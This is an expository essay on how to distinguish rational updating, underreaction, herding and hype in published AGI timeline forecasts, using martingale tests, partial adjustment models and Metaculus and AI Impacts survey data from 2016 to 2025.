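# Underreaction, herding or hype: how to tell them apart in the time series of AGI forecasts

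## Why a forecast that keeps moving one way needs an explanation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Forecasters mostly publish a median date, by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. After 2020 those dates moved decades earlier. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median went from about 50 years away to 2031 by December 2024, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The dates were still moving in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecast for AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers forward to 2027.

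A revision is a change in a forecast, and drift is a long run of revisions that mostly go the same way. Drift needs an explanation because a forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision already has a reason to make it. If AGI forecasters could have known in 2021 that they would name an earlier date in 2022, they should have named it in 2021. Perhaps they adjusted too slowly to news (underreaction), copied one another (herding), or let excitement push their forecasts too far (hype). Or perhaps they made no mistake, and the news happened to keep pointing the same way.

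### The martingale property

A rational forecaster, in the sense that matters here, uses all the information she has and updates by the rules of probability. Her forecasts then obey a simple rule:

E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability she gives today, Iₜ is everything she knows today, and E is the average over everything that might happen before her next forecast, weighted by probability. In words, her expected next probability equals her current one. Probability theorists call such a sequence a martingale.

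Suppose a forecaster gives AGI before 2040 a 30% chance, and a large new AI model is due next month. If the model impresses her, she will raise her forecast to 45%. If it disappoints her, she will lower it to 15%. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the average of her possible new forecasts is 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 15% = 30%, which matches her current forecast. She knows that it will change by 15 points but not in which direction. Now suppose she is 70% sure that the model will impress her. The average becomes 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 15% = 36%, so she should raise her forecast to 36% before the model comes out.

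Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives the rule in a few lines. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E). The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of the two possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is.

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) notes that nobody can rationally give more than a 50% chance to their own probability later doubling. A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. A better-than-even chance of going from 30% to 60% would put that average above 30%, even if her probability fell to zero in every other case. By the same arithmetic, the chance of a rise from 20% to 80% is at most one in four. A rational forecaster should therefore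 not expect a large shift in her AGI forecast, though one would not be extraordinary.

### One run of revisions is weak evidence of error

The rule applies to the average over all the paths a forecast could take, and a published series is only one of them. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis (2023) objects to a stronger reading, which he attributes to Yudkowsky. Under this reading, a rational forecast follows a symmetric random walk, as likely to go up as down at every step, and steady movement in one direction is a sign of poor updating.

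But the rule does not require a forecast to be equally likely to rise or fall. Lewis takes a forecaster who in January 2022 gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Good news for Macron moves her to 63% and bad news to 54%. These average to 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad, which is plausible for a candidate she already thinks is ahead. She will therefore usually move up 3 points and sometimes down 6. Yudkowsky made the same point in his 2007 essay, where he wrote that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

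Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give a starker example, in which a politician will win an election unless he commits a gaffe first. Three days remain, with a 50% chance of a gaffe on each. An observer's forecast that he will win starts at 12.5% and, if he avoids a gaffe each day, rises to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. Every revision doubles the forecast, yet the observer is rational, because at each step an equally likely gaffe would have taken it to zero. With more days and a smaller daily risk, the rises become tiny. Augenblick and Rabin use this to prove that a single path of small movements is never enough to reject rationality at any reasonable level of confidence.

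Runs also happen by chance. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, regardless of earlier revisions, five in a row will go the same way one time in sixteen. A sluggish forecaster who repeats her last direction 80% of the time will produce such a run about four times in ten. A run of five should therefore multiply the odds of sluggishness by between six and seven, though the final odds still depend heavily on the starting odds. If the rational forecaster's chances were lopsided, like those in the Macron case, the run would be weaker evidence of sluggishness.

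The passage of time alone should push AGI forecasts later, because on a question with a deadline, every month without the event is evidence against it. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022) concludes that, on questions of the form "Will x happen by a given date?", a rational forecaster should expect her probability to fall for as long as x has not happened. (The average still balances, because there is also a small chance that x happens and the probability jumps to 100%.) Suppose she gives AGI a 50% chance within 20 years and thinks the risk is the same every year. Five years later, with no AGI and no other news, her probability should be about 41%, and her median date should be five years later than before. If the risk grows over time, her probability falls more slowly at first, but it still falls. AGI forecasts moved earlier instead, so something must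 have influenced forecasters strongly enough to outweigh the effect of passing time.

### Medians, means and the chance of AGI before 2040

The martingale property holds for a rational forecaster's probabilities. Most AGI series consist of median dates, which can violate the property even when the forecaster is perfectly rational.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will come in either 2035 (60% probability) or 2095 (40%), and knows she will find out next year which it is. Her median today is 2035. Next year it will either stay there or jump to 2095, so she knows that any change will be to a later date, and the median's expected value next year is 2059. Her mean date is 0.6 × 2035 + 0.4 × 2095 = 2059 today, and its expected value next year is also 2059. Similarly, her probability of AGI before 2040 is 60% today and will become either 100% or 0%, with an expected value of 60%.

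If she swaps the two weights, her median is 2095 and can only move earlier. So a foreseeable change in a median can go in either direction, depending on the shape of the distribution. AGI forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, which puts the median earlier than the mean. Once AGI arrives, the median and the mean will both equal its arrival date, and today's best estimate of that date is today's mean. Over the long run, this skew should therefore move medians later on average, which makes it a poor explanation for medians that moved earlier by decades.

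Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) show in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that if a forecaster is well calibrated and keeps using what she knew before, her whole forecast distribution is a martingale. So is any average over that distribution, such as the probability of an event or a mean. The result does not cover the median, because it is not an average of this kind.

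Tests based on a forecaster's mean date for AGI have two problems. The mean isn't finite if the forecaster gives any chance to AGI never arriving. And Augenblick and Rabin show that any single path of means could come from a rational forecaster if the possible outcomes lie far enough apart. We therefore can't tell whether a ten-year revision is large without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was to begin with. The better tests use probabilities because they have a fixed scale, from 0 to 1.

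The practical approach is to pick a fixed date, such as 2040, and track the probability that AGI arrives before it. In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) call such a series a threshold martingale, meaning the probability, updated as information comes in, that an unknown quantity will fall below a fixed threshold. The probability of "AGI within ten years" doesn't qualify, because the deadline changes each time someone asks.

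Foster and Stine also show that if a threshold probability starts at π and the question eventually resolves, the squared revisions should add up on average to π(1 − π), which is 0.21 for a start of 30%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the same balance holds over any stretch of time, with the expected squared movement equal to the expected fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p). In the earlier example, going from 30% to either 45% or 15% is a squared movement of 0.15² = 0.0225, and uncertainty falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.1875, also a drop of 0.0225. Movement beyond the expected amount is called excess movement, and it is a sign that a forecaster is revising her forecast more than her new information justifies. Foster and Stine found it in two simple statistical models that recomputed a basketball team's chance of winning every 15 seconds, and the excess was larger in the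 model that left out the time left to play.

If a series of AGI forecasts gives only median dates, converting them into probabilities requires guessing the shape of the distribution around each median. Even a perfect series covers only one question, which has not resolved, whereas the basketball models covered thousands of games.

### Revisions, the consensus and four explanations

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, gave economists a way to check the martingale idea. If forecasts use all the information in earlier forecasts, revisions should be uncorrelated with past revisions. When the correlation between one revision and a later one, called the autocorrelation of revisions, is positive, forecasts tend to keep moving in the same direction. When it is negative, they tend to reverse. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed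 a positive correlation. Drift is thus common among professional forecasters and not peculiar to forecasts about AI. Wilkinson and Ferro caution that although one can look at whether revisions average zero and are uncorrelated, a formal test needs further assumptions about how the revisions behave.

The consensus, meaning the mean or median of a group's forecasts, can be revised in a different pattern from the individual forecasts behind it. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2017) found that individual professional forecasters typically overreacted to information while their consensus underreacted. This can happen if each forecaster sees only part of the news, or a noisy version of it. Each may overreact to what they see, while the average still adjusts to all of the news only gradually. A consensus can also move without anyone revising a forecast,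 because different people have started answering.

To compare the explanations, suppose a new AI system comes out that justifies raising the chance of AGI before 2040 from 30% to 50%.

When forecasters underreact, they move to 40% at first and reach 50% over the following months, though nothing more has happened. One cause is conservatism, the tendency to give new evidence too little weight. Another is that people do not revisit their forecasts every time something happens. In *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008) tracked average economic forecasts after shocks to the economy and found that the errors took between six months and a year to halve. At that pace, at most an eighth of the original error is left after three years. If AGI forecasters are about as slow, which is a guess, underreaction to a single event cannot keep a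 series drifting for four years. A drift that long would require a stream of events, with forecasters slow to react to each one.

Herding means moving towards other people's forecasts further than the information in those forecasts warrants. Some deference is sensible, because a well-informed person's forecast is itself evidence. But suppose a few prominent forecasters move to 70%, and everyone else follows them to 65% despite knowing that the prominent few had no extra information. The forecasts are now closer together than they would be if everyone had read the evidence independently, and they share an error that averaging cannot remove. Herding is hard to identify because shared news, public information that reaches all forecasters at about the same time, also moves them together without any copying.

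If hype pushes forecasts to 70% when the evidence supports 50%, they overshoot and then come back down as the excitement fades. Such excess movement is not rare. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could account for. That figure includes excess movement from any cause, so a similar figure for AGI forecasts would not by itself show hype.

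A rational forecaster moves to 50% immediately and stays there until more news arrives. Her forecast can still drift if the news keeps surprising her in the same direction, for instance when a trend she expected to stall continues year after year. She differs from the sluggish forecaster because each surprise could have gone the other way, and her forecast would then have moved the other way too.

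Several of these explanations can apply at once, and some look identical for years. While excitement is building, hype produces the same steady movement as underreaction, so we cannot distinguish them by the correlations between neighbouring revisions. We can use revisions further apart, or the forecast errors once questions resolve. The table shows what each explanation predicts on average over a period when the news makes AGI look nearer.

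| Explanation | Revisions one step apart | Revisions far apart | Differences between forecasters | Eventual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational learning | Uncorrelated, though a single series may still run one way | Uncorrelated | Shrink as people come to share the same evidence; remain where their information differs | Average out to zero over many questions, and earlier revisions do not predict them |
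| Underreaction | Positive correlation | Correlation fades towards zero as forecasters catch up | Widen after news if some people adjust sooner, then narrow | Events come sooner than forecast, because forecasters had not yet moved far enough |
| Herding | Positive correlation in the consensus if people follow leaders one after another; little if they copy at once | No fixed sign; a sharp turn if the leaders change their minds | Smaller than the differences in people's information warrant | Large and shared, in either direction, so that averaging does not cancel them |
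| Hype | Positive correlation while excitement builds | Negative correlation, as forecasts move back | Narrow if excitement reaches everyone; widen if it catches only some | Events come later than forecast, because forecasters had moved too far |

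## The AGI forecasts of 2020 to 2024 and how they were collected

Much of the talk about shrinking AGI timelines is based on a pair of Metaculus questions and a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times. Tests for underreaction, herding or hype work best when the same people keep answering the same question, and neither source quite meets that condition.

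### Two questions on Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their forecast at any time. The site scores users on accuracy, so they have a reason to update their forecasts when there is news. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a 2023 news article in The Decoder, summarises the conditions of both AGI questions.

The easier question is when someone will build, test and publicly announce a "weakly general" AI, which can do tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. For example, it must solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A single system must do all of this and be able to explain how it works, so a bundle of specialised programs would not count.

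The harder question adds robotics. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which a human judge asks questions designed to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a model car from instructions, show expertise in many fields and pass difficult intelligence tests. This is the question whose forecast fell from 50 years away to 2031. 80,000 Hours considers its definition too strict in requiring robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, and too lax in not requiring long-running independent work or new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet every condition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

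Both questions also depend on an announcement. If a company had a capable system but saw no point in testing it on an old video game, the weakly general question would stay open.

On Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median was 2050 in early 2020 and October 2042 about two years later. By the time of The Decoder's article it was January 2026. In January 2025 the question page showed a median of 11 December 2026, with a 25% chance of a date before September 2025 and a 25% chance of one after October 2029. The median therefore came forward by about 24 years in a little over three years and then slipped back by eleven months. The harder question followed a similar pattern. Its median was October 2031 in The Decoder's article, was still 2031 in December 2024, and had moved to 2033 by February 2026. On both questions, nearly all of the fall happened before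 the end of 2023.

The timing of the fall over the earlier years is less certain. The Decoder puts the harder question's median at mid-2057 a year before its article, which would mean a drop of about 26 years in twelve months. That figure comes from the article alone, and the article is imprecise about how much forecasts changed in a year. It says the community had "again" brought its date forward by about 25 years within a year, but its own figures for the weakly general question show a fall of about 17 years over that year and 24 since 2020. The 2057 date is possible, since it lies between the 2070 or so implied by the 2020 forecast and the 2031 that followed. But when a series is moving quickly, misdating a forecast by a month or two can introduce an error of several years, so no test should depend on the 2057 figure.

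Other summaries also need careful reading. A chart caption in 80,000 Hours' review gives the fall in the Metaculus forecast as 50 years to five and labels the figure a mean, but the review's text labels it a median. In December 2024, a median of 2031 was six or seven years away, not five.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it used NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added four more venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers keep the invitation vague about the topic, pay respondents and send many reminders so that the survey does not attract only people with strong views. In 2023 they invited about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. These respondents are probably less selected for interest in AGI than Metaculus users, but they have no particular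 skill in forecasting.

The survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) has two questions that could each be read as a question about AGI. One is about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other is about full automation of labour, the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. For the tasks question, they were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, whereas a Metaculus forecaster has to allow for wars and bans.

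Half of the respondents say in how many years the chance that it will have happened reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, which gives that person's probability for every year. They then average these probabilities across respondents for each year. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

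Averaging the years directly would not work, because a few enormous answers would dominate the mean. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that in 2023 the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

The median answer to the tasks question was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The fourth survey, from 2024, is harder to use because AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, describes the results as "sooner than we thought" but gives no median year. That suggests the dates moved earlier again, but not by how much.

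| Collected | Question | People in the sample | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Metaculus, weakly general AI | about 20 | 2050 |
| 2022 | Metaculus, weakly general AI | – | October 2042 |
| 2023 | Metaculus, weakly general AI | 747 | January 2026 |
| January 2025 | Metaculus, weakly general AI | 1,554 | December 2026 |
| 2020 | Metaculus, general AI with robotics | – | about 2070 |
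| 2022 | Metaculus, general AI with robotics | – | mid-2057 (The Decoder only) |
| 2023 | Metaculus, general AI with robotics | – | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | Metaculus, general AI with robotics | over 1,000 | 2031 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts, all tasks | 352 | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | AI Impacts, all tasks | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts, all tasks | 2,778 | 2047 |
| June–August 2022 | AI Impacts, all occupations | 738 | 2164 |
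| October 2023 | AI Impacts, all occupations | 2,778 | 2116 |
| 2024 | AI Impacts, all tasks | 1,580 | no year in the summary |

The three dated surveys give only two revisions for the tasks question, one of them tiny, which is too few to estimate how revisions correlate. The forecast barely moved from about 2060 between 2016 and 2022. Six years without AGI should by themselves have pushed the date later, so the researchers must have become somewhat more optimistic about progress.

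The 13-year drop in the researchers' median forecast between 2022 and 2023 corresponds to a rise of perhaps only six to ten percentage points in their pooled probability of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. In 2022 that probability was 50%. The 2023 curve reaches 50% in 2047 and, on Adamczewski's figures, 80% in 2110. A straight line between those points gives about 56% for 2060, and the real curve is probably a few points higher, because such curves tend to flatten as they rise. Where a forecast curve is nearly flat, a small change in probability moves the median by many years.

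The nearer dates in the same survey moved much less. The year by which the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving went from 2029 to 2027. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks in both years. The dates for these were one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

### How a date can move when nobody changes their mind

On the weakly general question, the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747 by 2023. Even if all the original forecasters remained, they made up less than 3% of the later group. The median could therefore have moved from 2050 to 2026 without anyone revising a forecast, if the newcomers gave earlier dates. That is unlikely, since the site rewards updating. But people who sought out an AGI question in the months after ChatGPT's release were probably more impressed by AI than the average person, and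 80,000 Hours suspects that these forecasters are unusually interested in AI. More than half of the question's forecasters in January 2025 had joined since The Decoder's count.

Metaculus also gives newer forecasts more weight, which strengthens the effect. Suppose 80 people forecast 2060 and never return, and 20 newcomers forecast 2035. The ordinary median is 2060. If each new forecast counts five times as much as an old one, the newcomers have 100 units of weight against 80, and the weighted median is 2035. The rule makes sense because people who have stopped visiting the site haven't taken in recent news. But a change in the published median is then not an average of individual changes. In a test for slow adjustment, a steady stream of newcomers could look like people slowly changing their minds.

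A question can also change. If Metaculus dropped the model car requirement from its harder question, the median would probably move earlier, because the system would have less to do. That shift would not be evidence of how forecasters respond to news. A similar shift could happen without any edit if users came to expect a more lenient reading of the rules.

AI Impacts is less exposed to these problems because it invites researchers by publication record and has kept its questions almost identical. Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues in 2023 had no notable effect on opinion. The field's rapid growth is a larger concern for comparisons with 2016, since the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years. Growth matters much less for the 13-year drop, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys were only about fourteen months apart. Most of that drop was probably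 a real change of opinion among researchers. This suggests that newcomers were not the only cause of the fall on Metaculus, though it doesn't show how much of the fall they account for.

These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the tasks question gave 2047 and the occupations question gave 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents to the occupations question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes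 the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the question rules out.

The question format also affects the forecasts. In 2023, people asked to name a year for each probability gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, compared with 34 years for people asked to name a probability for each period. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate. Adamczewski combined the tasks and occupations questions from the same survey, used medians instead of averages, and got 2073 rather than the headline 2047.

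None of this creates drift as long as the wording and the method stay the same, but comparing figures produced by different methods can mislead. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median answer to the occupations question was 100 years for a 50% chance, which points to 2116. That figure is a median of raw answers. The matching figure for 2023 is the 70 years mentioned above, which points to 2093, so the date moved 23 years earlier. Comparing the 2016 median with the pooled figure from 2023, which is also 2116, would wrongly show no change in seven years.

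Smaller differences come from data processing alone. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after improving its code and data cleaning. A one-year difference is much too small to explain a 13-year drop, but it is as large as the whole change between 2016 and 2022.

### The researchers who answered twice

Surveying the same people again is the cleanest way to rule out a change in respondents as the cause of a shift in forecasts. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. After exclusions, they could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. Under the original definition of high-level machine intelligence, this panel's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076.

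The change is not statistically significant. With only 49 people who disagreed widely, a shift of 14 years could easily be noise. A panel this small could also have missed a real shift of 13 years in the other direction, so it is weak evidence that researchers' views were stable.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new group of researchers, whose combined forecast was 2060. Their question set an easier target than the AI Impacts surveys did. Machines had to outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas the AI Impacts definition requires them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues also pooled the answers differently, and their method gives 2058 for the 2016 survey instead of 2061. An easier target should have produced an earlier date, so the closeness of 2058 and 2060 may hide a small shift towards later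 dates.

The fresh group did give different dates for some narrower achievements. It expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had expected 2059. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the difference. If so, researchers had taken that progress into account in their 2019 forecasts about writing, but their date for AI that could do nearly everything had not changed. They may have been slow to see what the new models implied, or they may have reasonably thought that writing a novel was a small part of general intelligence.

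## Underreaction: gradual adjustment after news

It is hard to say whether the researchers who answered in 2019 reacted too slowly to language models, because nobody knows how much those models should have changed their forecasts. Psychologists have avoided this problem by giving people evidence whose strength the psychologists can calculate exactly.

### Conservatism in the laboratory

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards described an experiment with two bags of poker chips. One holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people say there is about a 70% chance that this is the mostly red bag.

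The correct answer is about 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. Four of the reds cancel out the blues, and the other four raise the odds from 1:1 to (7/3)⁴, or about 30:1. People who answered 70% gave odds of 7:3, which would be correct after a single red chip.

That gap is typical. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, first published in 1968, Edwards (2013) estimated that people need between two and five observations to move as far as one observation should move them. He thought this was mainly because people understand what one chip means but don't see how quickly several add up.

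Someone who gives evidence too little weight catches up only as later evidence keeps surprising her. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the bag is mostly red, she expects the next chip to be red 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The true figure is about 69%, so red chips turn up more often than she expects and her forecast drifts upwards. If AGI forecasters are conservative in this sense, their forecasts will drift only while new evidence keeps arriving.

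But Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism shrank as each observation became less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to very weak evidence. They told 500 people what was in two decks of cards, showed them a card from one of the decks, and asked how likely the card was to have come from each. The decks varied, so the card was sometimes strong evidence and sometimes nearly worthless.

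On average, people overreacted when the card should have moved them from 50% to less than about 64%, and underreacted when it should have moved them higher. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. The curve Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers implies that a card that should move people from 50% to 90% moves them to only about 83%, while one that should move them to 52% moves them to about 53%.

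Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern where people have money at stake. In betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and in S&P 500 options, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. News usually carries less information about an outcome that is far off.

AGI is a distant outcome, and most AI news carries little information about its date. If AGI forecasters resemble these participants and traders, they overreact to routine announcements and underreact to the few that matter most. A test that pools all the news could miss both errors. Both may also shrink with experience, as they did for participants in the card experiment.

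### The partial adjustment model

Economists often describe slow forecasters with a simple equation:

F(t) = F(t−1) + k[B(t) − F(t−1)]

F(t) is the forecast in period t, B(t) is the forecast that the evidence warrants, and k is the share of the gap that forecasters close in each period. Forecasters adjust fully at once if k is 1 and never move if it is 0.

Suppose forecasters revise once a quarter, k is 0.25, and a new AI model justifies bringing their date for AGI forward by 12 years. They move the date 3 years in the first quarter, which leaves 9, and then 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27 years in the next three quarters. After one year they have covered about 8 of the 12 years, and after two years nearly 11.

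Each revision is 75% as large as the one before. In practice, fresh news arrives every quarter and makes the revisions less regular, but the correlation between neighbouring revisions is still 0.75. For revisions a year apart, it is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32.

The test that Nordhaus proposed follows directly from this model. Let r(t) be the revision, F(t) − F(t−1), and let n(t) be the news, B(t) − B(t−1). Subtracting last period's version of the equation from this period's gives:

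r(t) = (1 − k) r(t−1) + k n(t)

If B already reflects all the available evidence, nobody can predict n(t). A regression of revisions on past revisions therefore has a slope of 1 − k. The slope is 0 if forecasters adjust fully at once, and it is 0.75 in the example.

Another test compares revisions with the errors that remain after them. Rearranging the model shows that the gap still to close, B(t) − F(t), equals r(t) × (1 − k)/k. If x is the eventual outcome, then:

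x − F(t) = [(1 − k)/k] r(t) + unpredictable error

With k at 0.25, the slope is 3. In the example, the adjustment remaining after each move is three times that move, with 9 years left after the first move of 3 years and 6.75 left after the next move of 2.25 years.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, ran the error test on professional forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010. The slope was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. When forecasters raised their average forecast by one percentage point, inflation later exceeded the new forecast by 1.23 points on average. That implies a k of about 0.45 per quarter. The estimate is imprecise even with four decades of data, since two standard errors either side of the slope gives a range for k of about 0.3 to 0.8.

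The delay also depended on the event. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found little sign of slow adjustment after the attacks of 11 September 2001, probably because nobody could miss the news. ChatGPT was similarly hard to miss for anyone who followed AI, so we might expect a quick response. The card experiment instead suggests that people underreact to strong evidence. Both could be right if people notice a large event immediately but underestimate how much it implies.

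The error test needs an outcome, so it can be run on narrower AI milestones that have been settled but not on AGI itself. Nordhaus's test needs only the forecasts. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, applied it to nearly 190,000 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries, measuring revisions over three months. The slope was between 0.4 and 0.5 for a country's average forecast and about 0.2 for individual forecasters.

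A single episode could distort even this large dataset. Dovern and colleagues left the forecasts from December 2008, after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, out of their main results. When they included that month, one of their slopes for advanced economies rose above 1, which in the partial adjustment model would mean that forecasters were moving away from the evidence.

### How a group can be slower than its members

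A group's average can adjust slowly even if every member is rational. Suppose news arrives that justifies moving a forecast by 12 years, and each month a quarter of the people who have not yet looked at it do so. Each person moves her forecast the full 12 years as soon as she looks. The average moves 3 years in the first month, then 2.25, then 1.69, as in the earlier example. The delay need not be a mistake if looking takes time and people have other things to do. Economists call this sticky information.

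Alternatively, everyone looks at once but sees a different, unreliable part of the evidence. The evidence as a whole might warrant moving 12 years, while one forecaster's part suggests 20 and another's suggests 4. Each knows that her part is unreliable, so she moves only half as far as it suggests. They move 10 years and 2, so their average moves 6. Averaging cancels the errors in their evidence, but the average still moves only half as far as it should because each forecaster halved her own move. The average moves the other 6 years as they see more of the evidence.

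Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that both situations lead to the same regression as the partial adjustment model. With sticky information, k is the share of people who update each period. When people see different evidence, k is the weight they put on new evidence.

Dovern and colleagues could distinguish sticky information from noisy information because they had the individual forecasts. Under sticky information, a slope of 0.5 would mean that only half of the forecasters updated in any three months, but between 80% and 90% did. Economists' average forecasts therefore seem to adjust slowly mainly because forecasters are cautious about noisy evidence.

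That does not explain why the individual forecasters had a slope of 0.2, since a rational person's own revisions should be uncorrelated. Some of them may have moved gradually on purpose. A forecaster who changes her forecast every month can look unreliable, so she may publish smaller revisions than she thinks are warranted. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that this motive produces the same relationship between errors and revisions. They doubt it is the main cause of the delay in inflation forecasts, because they found similar results for consumers, who have no reputation as forecasters to protect. Reputation could matter more for public figures known for a particular AGI date.

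Metaculus forecasters who have seen only part of the evidence can learn from others through the site's median, whereas the economists in the US inflation survey could not see the average before they answered. Slow adjustment on Metaculus is therefore more likely to come from people who rarely update their forecasts, although the site limits this effect by giving newer forecasts more weight.

Sticky information can also make a median stay still and then jump. Suppose everyone starts at 2045 and moves to 2033 on looking at the news, again with a quarter of the remaining people looking each month. After two months 44% have moved, but the median is still 2045. In the third month the share reaches 58% and the median jumps to 2033. Disagreement among real forecasters makes the jump smoother, but a sudden step in a median still does not prove that people changed their minds suddenly.

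### Slope or step on Metaculus

The Metaculus medians did not fall steadily after 2020. The median on the weakly general question dropped from 2050 in early 2020 to 2032 that August. It then rose to as late as 2047 by October 2021, according to Greg Colbourn's comment on Leong's (2022) *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. By 12 April 2022, when Leong was writing, it had fallen back to 2036. The median on the harder question also rose during 2021.

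The rise counts against the idea that forecasters were slowly absorbing GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. If they had been, their dates should have continued to move earlier during 2021. Instead, the median moved 15 years later in 14 months, and the passage of time accounts for only about one of those years. Colbourn wondered whether forecasters had expected GPT-4 and were disappointed when OpenAI did not announce it. That would be a reaction to the lack of news rather than a slow reaction to GPT-3.

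By March 2023 both dates were much closer. Leong (2023) reported this in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. In the comments, the user Gabe M fitted straight lines to the forecasts on the harder question. The forecast date came forward by 5.5 years per calendar year over the whole series, and by 16 years per calendar year from the start of 2022.

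Gabe M also calculated when the forecast date for AGI on each line would match the current date. The longer line gave 9 October 2025 and the steeper one gave 31 October 2023. AGI as the question defines it did not arrive on either date. Gabe M had stated that the calculation assumed forecasters would keep updating in the same way, and they did not.

The longer line fit the data poorly even when Gabe M posted it. It falls by 5.5 years per year and meets the present in October 2025, so it passes through about 2040 in March 2023, when the median was actually about 2033. The 2040 date is too late because the line averages the rise of 2021 with the fall that followed. The steeper line fits much better. It passes through about 2040 at the end of October 2022 and about 2033 in March 2023, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median on 31 October 2022 as 2040.

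The partial adjustment model predicts that after a single piece of news, each move will be smaller than the last, so forecasts would not fall in a straight line. For them to keep falling by 16 years per year, forecasters would have needed a steady supply of news. The flattening after 2023 could mean that forecasters had finished catching up, or that they had been keeping up all along and the news had become less surprising.

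Another commenter, dsj, saw one steep fall in early 2022 in the same graph, followed by a fairly flat, noisy stretch. The median for the harder question was not flat, since it moved from 2040 to about 2033 in five months. The description fits the weakly general question better. The blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) recorded that question's median as January 2032 on 21 April 2022, January 2029 on 19 June and October 2027 on 9 December. The moves became progressively smaller after the plunge in April.

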